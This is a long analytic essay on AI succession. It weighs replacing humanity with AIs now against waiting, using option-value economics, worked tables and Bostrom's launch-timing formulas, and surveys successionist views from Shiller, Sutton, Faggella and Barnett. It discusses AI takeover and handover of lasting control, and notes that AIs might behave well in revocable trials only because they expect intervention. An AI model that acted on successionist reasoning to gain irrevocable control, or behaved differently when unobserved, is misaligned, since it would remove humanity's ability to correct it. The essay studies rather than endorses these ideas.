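# Waiting before AI replaces humanity: irreversibility, option value and the cost of delay

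## The choice between replacing humanity now and deciding later

AI succession means that artificial intelligences (AIs) replace humans as the beings who run civilization and shape its future. Some philosophers, computer scientists and technologists would welcome it because they think AIs could live better lives than humans do, or carry consciousness further into the universe. Critics usually answer that human beings have a value no machine could replace, or that nobody knows whether a machine can have a life that goes well or badly. Another reply concerns timing, and it applies even if an AI civilization would be worth more than a human one. Humans could wait a hundred or a thousand years and still create that civilization, but they could not undo their replacement once it had happened. The universe will also have usable stars for so long that waiting may lose almost nothing by comparison.

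*Replacement* is a succession after which no humans remain, or none with any say. A *handover* is a succession that gives AI lasting control over society while humans go on living. Teslo (2026) wrote in *Handing over humanity* that few people around San Francisco's AI industry seemed to want humans gone, but that many regarded rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better possible outcomes.

Replacement requires a lasting handover. A city that lets software drive its taxis can later stop using it, so the city has only delegated a task. A handover that leaves the surviving humans with no say counts as replacement, however comfortably they live. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, doubts that humans would survive for long even as dependants, because they would use up resources and serve no purpose to the superior beings in charge.

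### Who the successionists are

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) is the fullest philosophical statement of the case for replacement. He argues that once people can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. Instead, people would raise artificial offspring in place of children, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. He calls this "the good and decent thing" but does not commit himself to saying it is a duty, and he would allow a token number of humans to live on in small communities. He assumes that conscious artificial minds are possible, and says that readers who cannot accept his conclusion should feel pressure to give up one of his assumptions.

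Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks succession is inevitable, either to AIs or to humans whom AI has augmented. His argument, given in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is that no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. Inevitability would not make succession good, and Sutton accepts that some successions would be bad. But he thinks people should take pride in it, and in *The future of AI* (2026), a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he urged his audience to embrace AI as the next big step in the development of the universe. He told Patel that any such change should be voluntary. When a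 journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that wiped humanity out, his answer, in the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, began, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has done the most to popularize the idea. He hosts *The Trajectory*, an interview series about what should come after humans and how to define a "worthy successor", and in September 2025 he held a symposium on the theme at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox (*The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, 2026). Staff from three leading AI companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, also attended. In his speech, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and suggested that humanity may not be the best torch available. Shapiro, who once held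 a similar view but has dropped it, interprets Faggella as saying that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside (*AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, 2026).

Writers disagree about how many people hold this view. Samuel insists that it is not fringe, Shapiro describes a small but growing group, and Teslo thinks it is uncommon even in San Francisco. All three rely on the people they have met or read. Torres adds that many technologists who want something beyond humanity reject AI succession because they hope to become the superior beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Transforming humans in this way raises different questions from leaving the world to AIs.

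The subject reached a much larger public in 2026. On 5 October Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. The post had 5.6 million views when Torres reproduced it in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). In November Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that executives at other AI companies objected to a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Castro reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to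 surrender human free will, and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes.

### The moral views behind the dispute

Two people can agree on every fact about an AI civilization and still disagree about whether to create it, because they hold different moral theories. On the *total view*, the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, whoever enjoys it. A world of ten billion happy AIs is therefore better than a world of eight billion equally happy humans, even if no human lives to see it. A *person-affecting view* counts only the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway, so the happiness of those ten billion AIs is no reason to create them, while any loss to the eight billion humans is a reason not to. On the *rights view*, nobody may kill or dispossess existing people merely because the outcome would be better. The last two views often lead to the same conclusion, but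 not always. If AIs seized every house and government on Earth and then kept the former owners in greater luxury than before, someone with a person-affecting view might approve, but a defender of rights would not.

Since nobody knows how any of these futures would turn out, much of the argument uses *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a one in ten chance of saving a thousand lives is worth a hundred lives. *Moral uncertainty* is doubt about which moral view is correct, rather than about what will happen. A person might be certain that AIs are conscious and happy, and still be unsure whether the total view or the rights view is correct.

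### What humanity could choose, and what it could delay

One option is to replace humanity now, meaning as soon as worthy successors exist. Shiller takes this position, holding that replacement should begin once better creatures are possible, even if it then takes generations.

A second option is to wait, leaving humans in place and in charge and deciding later, with replacement still a possible choice. A commenter on *The memetics of AI successionism*, an online essay, summarized this as "Let future people choose AI, not us". Patel made a similar point to Sutton, who had said that he was open to change because the present state of the world is pretty bad. Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was ruining the country, but would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before accepting it.

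The remaining option is never to replace humanity, whatever anyone learns. *Why I am not a successionist*, another online essay, comes close to this position. It explicitly favors a future in which humanity's own descendants spread across the planets, even if they do so more slowly and with less total welfare than an AI successor would achieve. It supports building a worthy AI successor only if human extinction were nearly inevitable anyway.

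For a long time, waiting to decide whether AI should replace humanity would look the same as deciding never to allow it, because humans would be running things either way. But people who plan to decide later have a reason to preserve the knowledge and resources that an AI civilization would need, while people who have ruled out replacement could support a permanent ban.

People who argue about delay use "waiting" to mean at least three different things, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them.

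Three separate steps could be delayed. The first is building advanced AI. Delaying it would also delay the medicines and other discoveries that AI might produce, and people whom it could have saved would die in the meantime. The second is a replacement or handover that nobody can revoke. The third is settling space. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach, so a civilization that sets out later has less to settle.

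The argument for waiting applies only to the irreversible step of handing control to AI. Humans could in principle build advanced AI next year, use it to cure diseases and send ships to other stars, and still keep the power to decide who inherits everything. The objection that sick people would die during a delay therefore applies only to a delay in building AI, unless someone shows that the cures depend on a handover. According to Mills, Amodei and others make this connection by reasoning that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational. But a hospital can use a drug that an AI discovered without giving the AI authority over the hospital. In his sentence about the bootloader, Musk treats building superintelligence, its departure for the stars and the end of humanity's purpose as a single event.

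Building superintelligence and letting it replace humanity may be harder to separate in practice than on paper. If Sutton is right that the most intelligent things around end up with the power, building superintelligence leads to succession whether or not anyone chooses it, and the only way to delay succession is to delay building superintelligence. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who similarly sees no option other than permanent rule by AI once superintelligence exists. Space settlement could also make the choice irreversible. AI colonists travelling near the speed of light would soon be impossible to recall, so a government that sent them out might hand a large part of the universe to AI permanently while believing that it had postponed the choice.

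### The argument for waiting, premise by premise

The argument below uses two more terms. *Cosmic value* is all the value that civilization descended from Earth could create with the resources it can reach. The *delay cost* is the fraction of cosmic value lost for each year that its creation starts later.

1. People alive today have moral claims that replacing them would violate.
2. Humanity can respect those claims now and still create an AI civilization later.
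3. Nobody can undo a replacement.
4. The delay cost is tiny, so even a long wait loses only a tiny fraction of cosmic value.
5. During the wait, people may learn something that bears on the choice.
6. So humanity should wait, and decide later.

The premises support two independent arguments for waiting, and an opponent has to defeat both. Premises 1, 2 and 4 support waiting as a courtesy, because existing people have claims and honouring them takes almost nothing from the future. This argument would hold even if nobody ever learned anything new. Premises 2 to 5 support waiting out of prudence. Even if existing people had no special claims, anyone who wants the best outcome would have a reason to choose after the evidence is in.

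A strict believer in the total view gives premise 1 no independent weight, because the welfare of people alive today is added to everyone else's. Suppose the reachable universe could support a trillion trillion lives. One billionth of that is a quadrillion lives, more than a hundred thousand times the present human population. Such a believer can therefore accept premise 4, that the loss is a tiny fraction, and still deny that it is small compared with the claims of eight billion people. The case for courtesy then fails, and the case for prudence has to support the conclusion alone.

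Shiller is harder to answer, because he respects the claims in premise 1. If couples freely raise artificial offspring and the last humans die old and with good company, it is hard to identify a person whose rights this would violate. His proposal also complicates premise 3, since a shrinking humanity could change its mind for several generations before the replacement became final. Almost everyone grants that extinction, once complete, is permanent. The disagreement over premise 3 is about whether people could revoke a handover, and whether waiting has permanent effects of its own.

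One such effect, raised by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, is that some people alive now will die during a delay when advanced AI might have saved them. He can concede that the fraction in premise 4 is tiny and reply that it measures the wrong thing, because on a person-affecting view the loss to those people is what matters, and no number of galaxies reached later makes up for it. This is an objection to building AI late. Whether it is also an objection to postponing the irreversible step depends on how far that step can be postponed without delaying the AI that might save those people.

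Premise 2 fails if the chance to create an AI civilization does not last. A catastrophe during the wait could end both the human future and the AI future; the yearly chance of that is the *background risk*. Or the people in charge could settle into an order that is very unlikely ever to change, a *lock-in*, and never take up the question again. Sutton's argument challenges an earlier step. If nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, nobody can wait on its behalf, and so nobody can act on the advice in the six lines above.

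Premise 5 makes the most modest claim, that people *may* learn something, so sceptics tend to dispute what would have to follow from it: that later generations would be wiser than this one, or would act on what they had learned even against their own interest. People who would never replace humanity have no objection to premises 1 to 4 but reject the conclusion. They think the answer is already known, and that calling the question open concedes something to the other side.

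## The case for waiting: the value of keeping a choice open

Economists developed the prudential argument for waiting in the 1970s for decisions about land, because standard cost-benefit analysis made planners too ready to approve irreversible projects.

### Forests and factories

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners could not know how much later generations would value them. The usual method was to average the possible values and treat the average as certain. Henry proved that planners who do this choose the irreversible project too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached the same conclusion about developing wild land.

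Suppose a road through a forest is worth 5, and the forest will turn out to be worth either 8 or 0, with equal chance. A planner who waits until the forest's value is clear can keep it if it is worth 8 and build the road if it is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 6.5 on average, which is more than the 5 from building now. A planner who compares only the road's value with the forest's average value of 4 would build the road, but 4 is what the forest is worth if it must be kept forever.

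*Option value* is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning more instead of having to choose now. Here it is 6.5 minus 5, or 1.5. Environmental economists often call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on how much people dislike risk.

The same reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to build a factory. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines one that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building today brings an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an expected profit of $386 in today's money, so the freedom to wait is worth $86.

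Pindyck also shows when the firm should not wait. If it must build now or never, it should build now, because it has no option to preserve. It should also build now if the factory costs less than $642, because the sales it would forgo during the year are worth more than the information. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) had already stated the general rule that a firm should commit only when deferring costs more than the information is worth.

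Pindyck and Avinash Dixit turned this idea into a general theory in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, then showed that their theory and the earlier work on land use the same formula. To apply it to AI succession, let *H* be the value of a future in which humans stay in charge, let *A* be the value of an AI civilization, and let E stand for expected value:

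option value = E[max(*A*, *H*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*H*])

The first term is the expected result of learning *A* and *H* and then choosing the larger. The second is the expected result of choosing today whichever has the larger average. Ignoring any losses from the delay itself, the difference is never negative, because someone who has seen the evidence can still make the choice they would have made without it.

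Keeping the choice open has value only if people are uncertain which future is better, later learn something that reduces the uncertainty, and are free to act on it. One of the choices must also be harder to reverse than the other. If humanity could hand the world to AIs and take it back a century later, it could simply try the arrangement. If refusing today meant refusing forever, there would be no option to keep.

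Fisher points out that the right to postpone a project is valuable only to someone who will learn something in the meantime, and that new information is useless to them once they have committed. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis for governments, likewise warns that delay brings no gain if nobody can find out what is unknown.

### A worked example for AI succession

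Suppose a human-led future is worth 1, and an AI civilization is worth either 2 or 0, with equal chance. It could be worth 0 because, for example, its members have no experiences. Suppose also that nobody knows today which value is right, but that people who wait will find out.

| Choice | Result if the AI civilization is worth 2 | Result if it is worth 0 | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Replace humanity now | 2 | 0 | 1 |
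| Never replace humanity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then choose | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Choosing either option now is worth 1, and waiting without any loss is worth 1.5, so the option value is 0.5. The *break-even loss* is the largest share of future value that waiting can destroy before choosing now becomes better. If waiting destroys a share *L*, it is worth 1.5 × (1 − *L*), which equals 1 when *L* is one third. Waiting would still be better if it destroyed 10% of all future value, but not if it destroyed 40%.

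This calculation assumes that delay shrinks the human-led future as much as the AI one. If delay shrinks only the AI future, waiting remains better until that future has lost half its value.

The option value is much smaller for someone who is confident in AI. At a 95% chance that the AI civilization is worth 2, replacing humanity now is worth 1.9. Waiting is worth 1.95, because it yields 1 instead of 0 in the remaining 5% of cases. The option value is therefore only 0.05, and the break-even loss is about 2.6%. The table below varies the chance of a good AI civilization and how good or bad it could be, while keeping the human-led future at 1.

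| Chance that AI civilization is good | Its value if good | Its value if bad | Best choice made now | Waiting | Break-even loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 95% | 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 2.6% |
| 99.9% | 2 | 0 | 1.998 | 1.999 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 500.5 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 2 | −2 | 1.8 | 1.95 | 7.7% |

Confidence therefore weakens the case for waiting but does not remove it. Someone who is 99.9% sure should still wait if the delay loses less than 0.05% of the value at stake.

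The case for waiting is weaker in the row with a value of 1,000. Many successionists think that AIs could use the universe to create far more value than humans would. If they are right, a small delay cost can outweigh the option value even at 50-50 odds. Defenders of waiting can answer that a human-led civilization would also have advanced technology and access to the same stars, so there is no obvious reason to value it at a thousandth of an AI civilization. They can also point to the last row, because a bad AI civilization might be worse than an empty universe, for example if it contained great numbers of suffering minds. The chance to avoid it would then be worth more.

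An option value can exist without being large, as economists found when they tried to measure it. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest. But uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests were worth to people in other countries. Similarly, a decision about succession may depend more on how good a person thinks each future would be than on the value of waiting.

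Waiting also has a higher payoff than ruling out AI succession forever. For someone who puts the chance of a good AI civilization at only 5%, permanent refusal is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.05. People who reject succession whatever its benefits would not accept these payoffs, but anyone who rejects it because it would probably go badly has a reason to leave the possibility open.

### When the evidence is weak or never comes

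So far, the people who wait learn for certain whether the AI civilization would be good or bad. Suppose instead that they receive a verdict that is right 80% of the time in either case, and that the odds were even beforehand. In 40% of cases they correctly approve a good AI civilization and get 2. In another 40% they correctly reject a bad one and get 1. In 10% they reject a good one and get 1, and in the last 10% they approve a bad one and get 0. The expected value is 1.3, so the option value falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the break-even loss from 33% to 23%. If the verdict is right only 60% of the time, the break-even loss is 9%. At 50% the verdict gives no information, so it isn't worth waiting for.

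Weak evidence is worth even less to people who are already confident. Someone who is 95% sure that the AI civilization would be good, and then gets an unfavorable result from the test that is right 80% of the time, should still be about 83% sure. They would go ahead anyway, so the test is worth nothing to them. Only a test that is right more than 95% of the time could change their decision. If the test is right 99% of the time, the option value is 0.04 and the break-even loss is about 2%.

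The evidence may also never arrive. If there is a one in ten chance that decisive evidence will appear, and the odds are otherwise even, then waiting is worth 1.05 and is justified only if it loses no more than about 5% of future value. If there is no chance of such evidence, the prudential argument fails because delay only loses value, and only the claims of people alive today could justify waiting.

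Waiting produces knowledge only if somebody uses the time well. Gan (2026) makes this point about safety research in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which models an AI laboratory that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and finish its most advanced system no more than twelve months late. In his main scenario, putting all the laboratory's computing power into safety research halves the danger about every 2.9 months. The laboratory would need at least 17.2 months of such work, out of the 30 available. If the research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes, the laboratory could not meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline, however it divided its computing power. Gan notes that nobody has measured this productivity. Extra time may do even less to advance research into whether AIs have experiences and whether their lives go well.

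Later generations must also be able and willing to use what they learn. If there is a 95% chance that AI would be good, waiting beats replacing humanity now only if those generations are about 95% likely to go ahead with the replacement when the evidence favors it, even if the delay itself does no harm. Otherwise, the good AI civilization too often never exists. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay about human extinction in general, raises a related worry that people in the worst futures would have neither the power nor the desire to reconsider.

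### Learning about AI without giving it control

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about a forest arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". AI may be different, because people might learn most about it by using it. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that if regulators discover harms by watching AI in use, society should generally adopt it faster, so that regulators find the problems sooner.

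This objection would be serious if we could learn about an AI civilization only by creating one and leaving. But firms that face a milder version of this problem have a middle option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can deploy AI at once, wait, or pay for a limited pilot. The pilot teaches the company how to use AI in its own work, which waiting would not, and leaves it free to abandon the project.

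Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a more general model in which a firm can raise the level of a technology but never lower it, and people learn both from raising it and from the passage of time. The regulator does not know what the firm will discover, or how far the firm will put its own profit above the harm to everyone else. They prove that a cap that adjusts as evidence arrives gives the regulator the best worst-case result. Holding the technology back now preserves the chance to stop later if the evidence is bad. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also found that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later.

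A pilot for AI succession would involve building AIs, studying them, and letting them manage a company or a town on terms that humans can revoke. People could learn a great deal from this about how AIs live and what they value. The early stages of Shiller's gradual replacement could also serve as a trial, as long as enough humans remained to change course.

A trial that humans can revoke cannot show how AIs would behave once nobody could take their power away, because AIs that expected humans to intervene might behave well for that reason alone. Running the same trial for more years would not remove this doubt, so people who wait will still have to judge the matter on imperfect evidence.

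### Choosing before anyone knows what is valuable

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) extended the argument from uncertainty about facts to uncertainty about values. A planner who knew everything about the forests around Paris might still be unsure whether wild nature matters for its own sake. Bostrom thinks humanity faces this kind of uncertainty about its whole future. People may be confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. He concludes that there is "great option value" in preserving, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognize value and steer toward it.

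He says that before a civilization settles its future, it should have far more intelligence, knowledge and sound judgment than people have now, as well as more technology and physical resources. It should also be much better at solving problems that require worldwide cooperation, and its values must not become corrupted along the way. Better cooperation and technology give it more futures to choose from, knowledge and judgment help it predict what each would be like, and uncorrupted values make it more likely to want a good one.

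Bostrom also imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish about its future, and supposes that everyone agrees on the wish. He argues that this would still be gravely dangerous, because people might choose a future that looked best at the time but was deeply flawed. Faggella's "worthy successor" could be such a wish. Even if everyone at his symposium had agreed on what makes a successor worthy, and engineers could build exactly that, the definition might be wrong. One of Bostrom's examples of a flawed future is a rich and capable civilization of machines without consciousness, which matches the result worth 0 in the worked example.

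Bostrom thinks humanity needs to keep developing toward a safer position. He compares humanity to a rocket in midair, which will crash if it saves fuel by hovering, whereas a rocket on its launch pad or in space is safe for a while. Waiting in his sense is therefore compatible with building new technology, including AI, as long as nobody closes off future options in the process. He regards a delay of even several million years as "brief" compared with the time a civilization could last.

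In his paper, "humanity" means intelligent life that began on Earth, so he is not defending the human species as such. He says that changing into something no longer biologically human might be very desirable, and that permanently preventing any such change could itself be a catastrophe. A successionist could accept all this and disagree with him only about whether people already know enough to choose.

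*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects the paper's main rule, which is to maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. It argues that people can improve the long-term future in many other ways, especially if some likely futures fall between excellent and nearly worthless. The case for keeping options open survives this criticism. If there are many middling futures, people have more to learn, because they must distinguish a fairly good AI civilization from a much better one.

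### Two percent against ten years

This reasoning came up in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible. In February 2024, Barnett asked there why so few of them favored speeding up AI. A user named emre kaplan replied that the changes AI brings would very likely be irreversible and that people were still learning about AI. Kaplan thought a 2% better chance of reaching "utopia" rather than "mediocrity" was far more important than reaching utopia ten years sooner.

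The benefit of waiting depends on how much better the excellent future is than the mediocre one. If the mediocre future is worth half as much, two percentage points are worth 1% of the excellent future, and ten years of delay would cancel that gain only if each year lost at least 0.1%. If the mediocre future is worth 90% as much, the gain is 0.2%, and the threshold falls to 0.02% a year. On Bostrom's view of delay, the true loss is far smaller than either figure. The gain of two percentage points is harder to defend, because Kaplan offered no evidence that ten years of delay would produce it.

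In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) accepts trades of this kind in principle. He says he would delay AI by one year to cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not by ten years to cut it by one percentage point. He measures the loss from delay in the lives of people who would die while waiting for better medicine, while kaplan measures it as a share of the whole future. Both discuss delaying AI development, not postponing only the transfer of lasting control.

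### Whether the argument would delay every large change

Barnett replied to kaplan that all actions are in some sense irreversible, and that large changes are usually less reversible than small ones. The argument therefore seemed to him to imply a rule of delaying all large changes. He asked whether delaying the industrial revolution would have been good, and thought such a rule would have held back a great deal of moral and material progress. In 2026 he added that he knew of no historical case in which such general caution had clearly proved right.

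Another user, Michael_PJ, replied that people at the time could not have used the information a delay would have brought. If they could have, he thought, delay might have been the right choice. The industrial revolution went well overall, but it may still have been an unwise gamble at the time.

The case for waiting also never depended on the size of a change. Industrialization did not require a single irreversible decision. Mills and railways were built one at a time, and Parliament could restrict child labor after seeing what happened in the mills. People could hardly have learned what factories would do to a town without building some. A long delay would also have kept generations in poverty, and they would have lost a large share of what they had at stake. Most large reforms are even easier to reverse, since a later government can repeal a tax or reopen a trade.

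Barnett's strongest evidence is the history of safety. Planes, cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer, he argues, because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. But when a plane crashed, engineers who wanted safer planes were still alive and able to redesign them. After AI replaced humanity, only the AIs could correct a mistake. They might fix faults in their technology or institutions, but if they had no experiences, or did not care about anything worthwhile, they would have no reason to see that as a fault.

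The argument does support caution about some parts of industrialization, such as burning coal and oil on a scale that permanently changes the climate. Even there, it does not simply favor waiting. The OECD chapter points out that governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions, and cannot undo the warming that occurs while they hesitate. When acting and waiting both have permanent effects, people have to compare the losses. The same applies to AI succession to the extent that waiting leads to deaths or puts parts of the universe out of reach.

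Barnett also objects that caution requires governments to coerce people, and he prefers a presumption of liberty. That is a serious drawback if the only way to wait is to stop people from developing AI. A rule against giving AI irrevocable control would restrict people much less, because companies could still build and sell AI systems. It would forbid only a step that a few people could otherwise impose on everyone else.

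## The case against waiting: AI heirs and the lives of people alive today

People who object to waiting usually have one of two reasons. Some care about the future as a whole and think AIs could inherit it with no great loss, or even with a gain. Others care about people alive today, many of whom will die during any delay that also holds back better medicine. Barnett makes both arguments, but they have little in common and need separate answers.

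### AIs as the next generation

Shiller's argument for replacement starts from the principle that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so at a fairly small sacrifice to themselves. Many people already apply this principle to public debt or the climate. Shiller adds that those generations do not have to be human. If artificial creatures would have much better lives, people who use the available resources for human children are choosing the worse world. The sacrifice for people alive today is small, because they give up only their human descendants.

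On this principle, delay is a loss because the better lives that could have been lived in the meantime never happen. But the principle gives people no reason to hurry while they are unsure that those lives would be better. If they replace themselves and are wrong about their successors, every later generation gets a worse world, which is the outcome Shiller wants them to avoid.

Barnett says that AIs replacing humanity would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive. But he disputes the argument for caution in Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom argued that extinction would forfeit so many future lives that even a tiny cut in its probability does more good than faster technology. Barnett thinks this is right about an asteroid, which would leave a dead or barely habitable planet. AIs that destroyed humanity, however, would presumably still exist afterwards,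 and could build a civilization and spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement" and thinks people should weigh it as the deaths of eight billion, not as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived.

The contrast holds only if the AIs can keep running without humans. Toby Tremlett, replying to Barnett's essay, pointed out that someone might misuse AI to make a bioweapon before AIs can look after themselves. If that killed everyone, the power plants would fail and the AIs would stop too, so the outcome would resemble that of the asteroid.

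Barnett's point matters less to the question of timing than it seems to, because defenders of waiting already grant that an AI civilization might be as good as a human one.

Barnett has also compared succession to the turnover of human generations. Everyone who ran the world in 1850 is dead, and people who did not exist then run it now. Each of those deaths was bad for the person who died, but civilization carried on. Barnett thinks that passing civilization from humans to AIs would be much the same change, with a different kind of heir. In his view, anyone who finds that change uniquely terrible must care about the human species as a category, beyond the individuals in it. As a test, he suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments and seeing whether they then look like favoritism.

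The comparison fits Shiller's slow replacement better than a violent takeover, since children do not usually kill their parents. But it leaves out two facts that make ordinary turnover fairly safe. First, children have the same kind of brain as their parents, which is strong evidence that they are conscious and can enjoy their lives. Second, each human generation leaves the next one free to decide about succession, whereas a generation that replaced humanity with AI would be the last human generation to have that choice.

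### What follows if nobody knows which heirs would be better

Barnett thinks nobody has good evidence about whether an AI civilization would contain more or less value than a human one. Critics have told him that AIs will probably not care about what humans care about. He answers that they are judging the AI future by human values, and that claims about what AIs will want need evidence about the goals they actually develop. He is more confident about consciousness, and considers it a deep confusion to assume that a biological brain can produce moral value but a computer cannot.

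If people can learn more before they choose, waiting is worth most when the two futures look equally good on average, so that someone choosing today has no reason to prefer either. Waiting is also worth more when the range of possible results is wider. In the earlier worked example, an AI civilization worth either 2 or 0 gave an option value of 0.5. If it were worth either 1.5 or 0.5, the option value would be only 0.25.

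Given such ignorance, Barnett advises suspending judgment until stronger evidence appears. Applied to an irreversible step, this advice means waiting. He would not extend it to building AI, though, because he thinks delay seriously harms people alive now.

Much therefore depends on whether researchers can resolve this uncertainty. They can study what goals AIs develop by examining systems that people still control, but finding out whether a machine has experiences may be much harder.

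Barnett also doubts that delay can have a lasting effect, even if people learn a great deal in the meantime. If humans are eventually going to lose control of the world, he argues, preventing an AI takeover today gives them some extra time on Earth, but who ruled in the twenty-second century will make no difference billions of years later. He says anyone who disagrees has to show that delay would put the world on a durably better course. He thinks most people would be deeply skeptical of such a claim about housing or health care.

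The commenter Denkenberger replied under the essay that the effects of preserving human control disappear completely only if losing control is certain. If the loss is 99% likely however long people hold on to it, and a future under human control would be worth 10% more than one under AI, then preserving control today adds 0.1% of the value of the whole future on average. That is worth far more than anything that could happen on Earth in a few centuries.

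Someone who is as uncertain as Barnett about the far future will not grant the 10%, because the AI future might be the better one. But even if people are bound to lose control, they may be able to influence what takes over. An AI that researchers have studied for a century might make a better heir than the first one a company manages to build, and its character could shape everything that came afterwards. Barnett's objection succeeds only if AI civilizations end up much the same wherever they start. He stresses how little anyone can predict about the far future, so he has no strong grounds for believing that either.

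### The people who would die during a delay

The other case against waiting is about people alive today rather than AI heirs. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes. He had already accepted in *Astronomical Waste* that a person-affecting view gives people more reason to want speed. In the 2026 paper he works out how much speed by asking when superintelligence should launch if the only aim is to give living people more and better years. He leaves out other considerations, including the interests of future generations and digital minds.

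Some opponents of rapid AI development compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die during surgery but will soon die anyway without it. Waiting might still be better if a more skillful surgeon is likely to become available.

His simplest model allows only two choices, launching at once or never. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence works as he hopes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes wrong, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of that disaster is *x*, launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years when *x* is below about 97%.

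The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Launching at once is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life became twice as good as well as longer, the limit would rise to 98.6%. Most of the work is done by the 1,400 years, however. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

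### How long Bostrom would wait

Even if a 97% risk is better than never launching, people could do better still by waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's next model supposes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today and *r* is the rate at which that risk declines. If the formula gives zero or less, people should launch at once. The table shows some of the results.

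| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | now | now | now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31 years in the top row follows from Bostrom's formula, although his table gives 14.3, apparently by mistake. Very fast progress shortens the delay because researchers soon finish most of the work, and very slow progress can also shorten it because waiting achieves little.

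If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still almost 19%. Another year of research would then cut the risk by about two percentage points. But in the model about 2.5% of the living would die during that year, and four in five of them would otherwise have gone on to very long lives. The gain and the loss are about equal, so waiting longer brings no net benefit.

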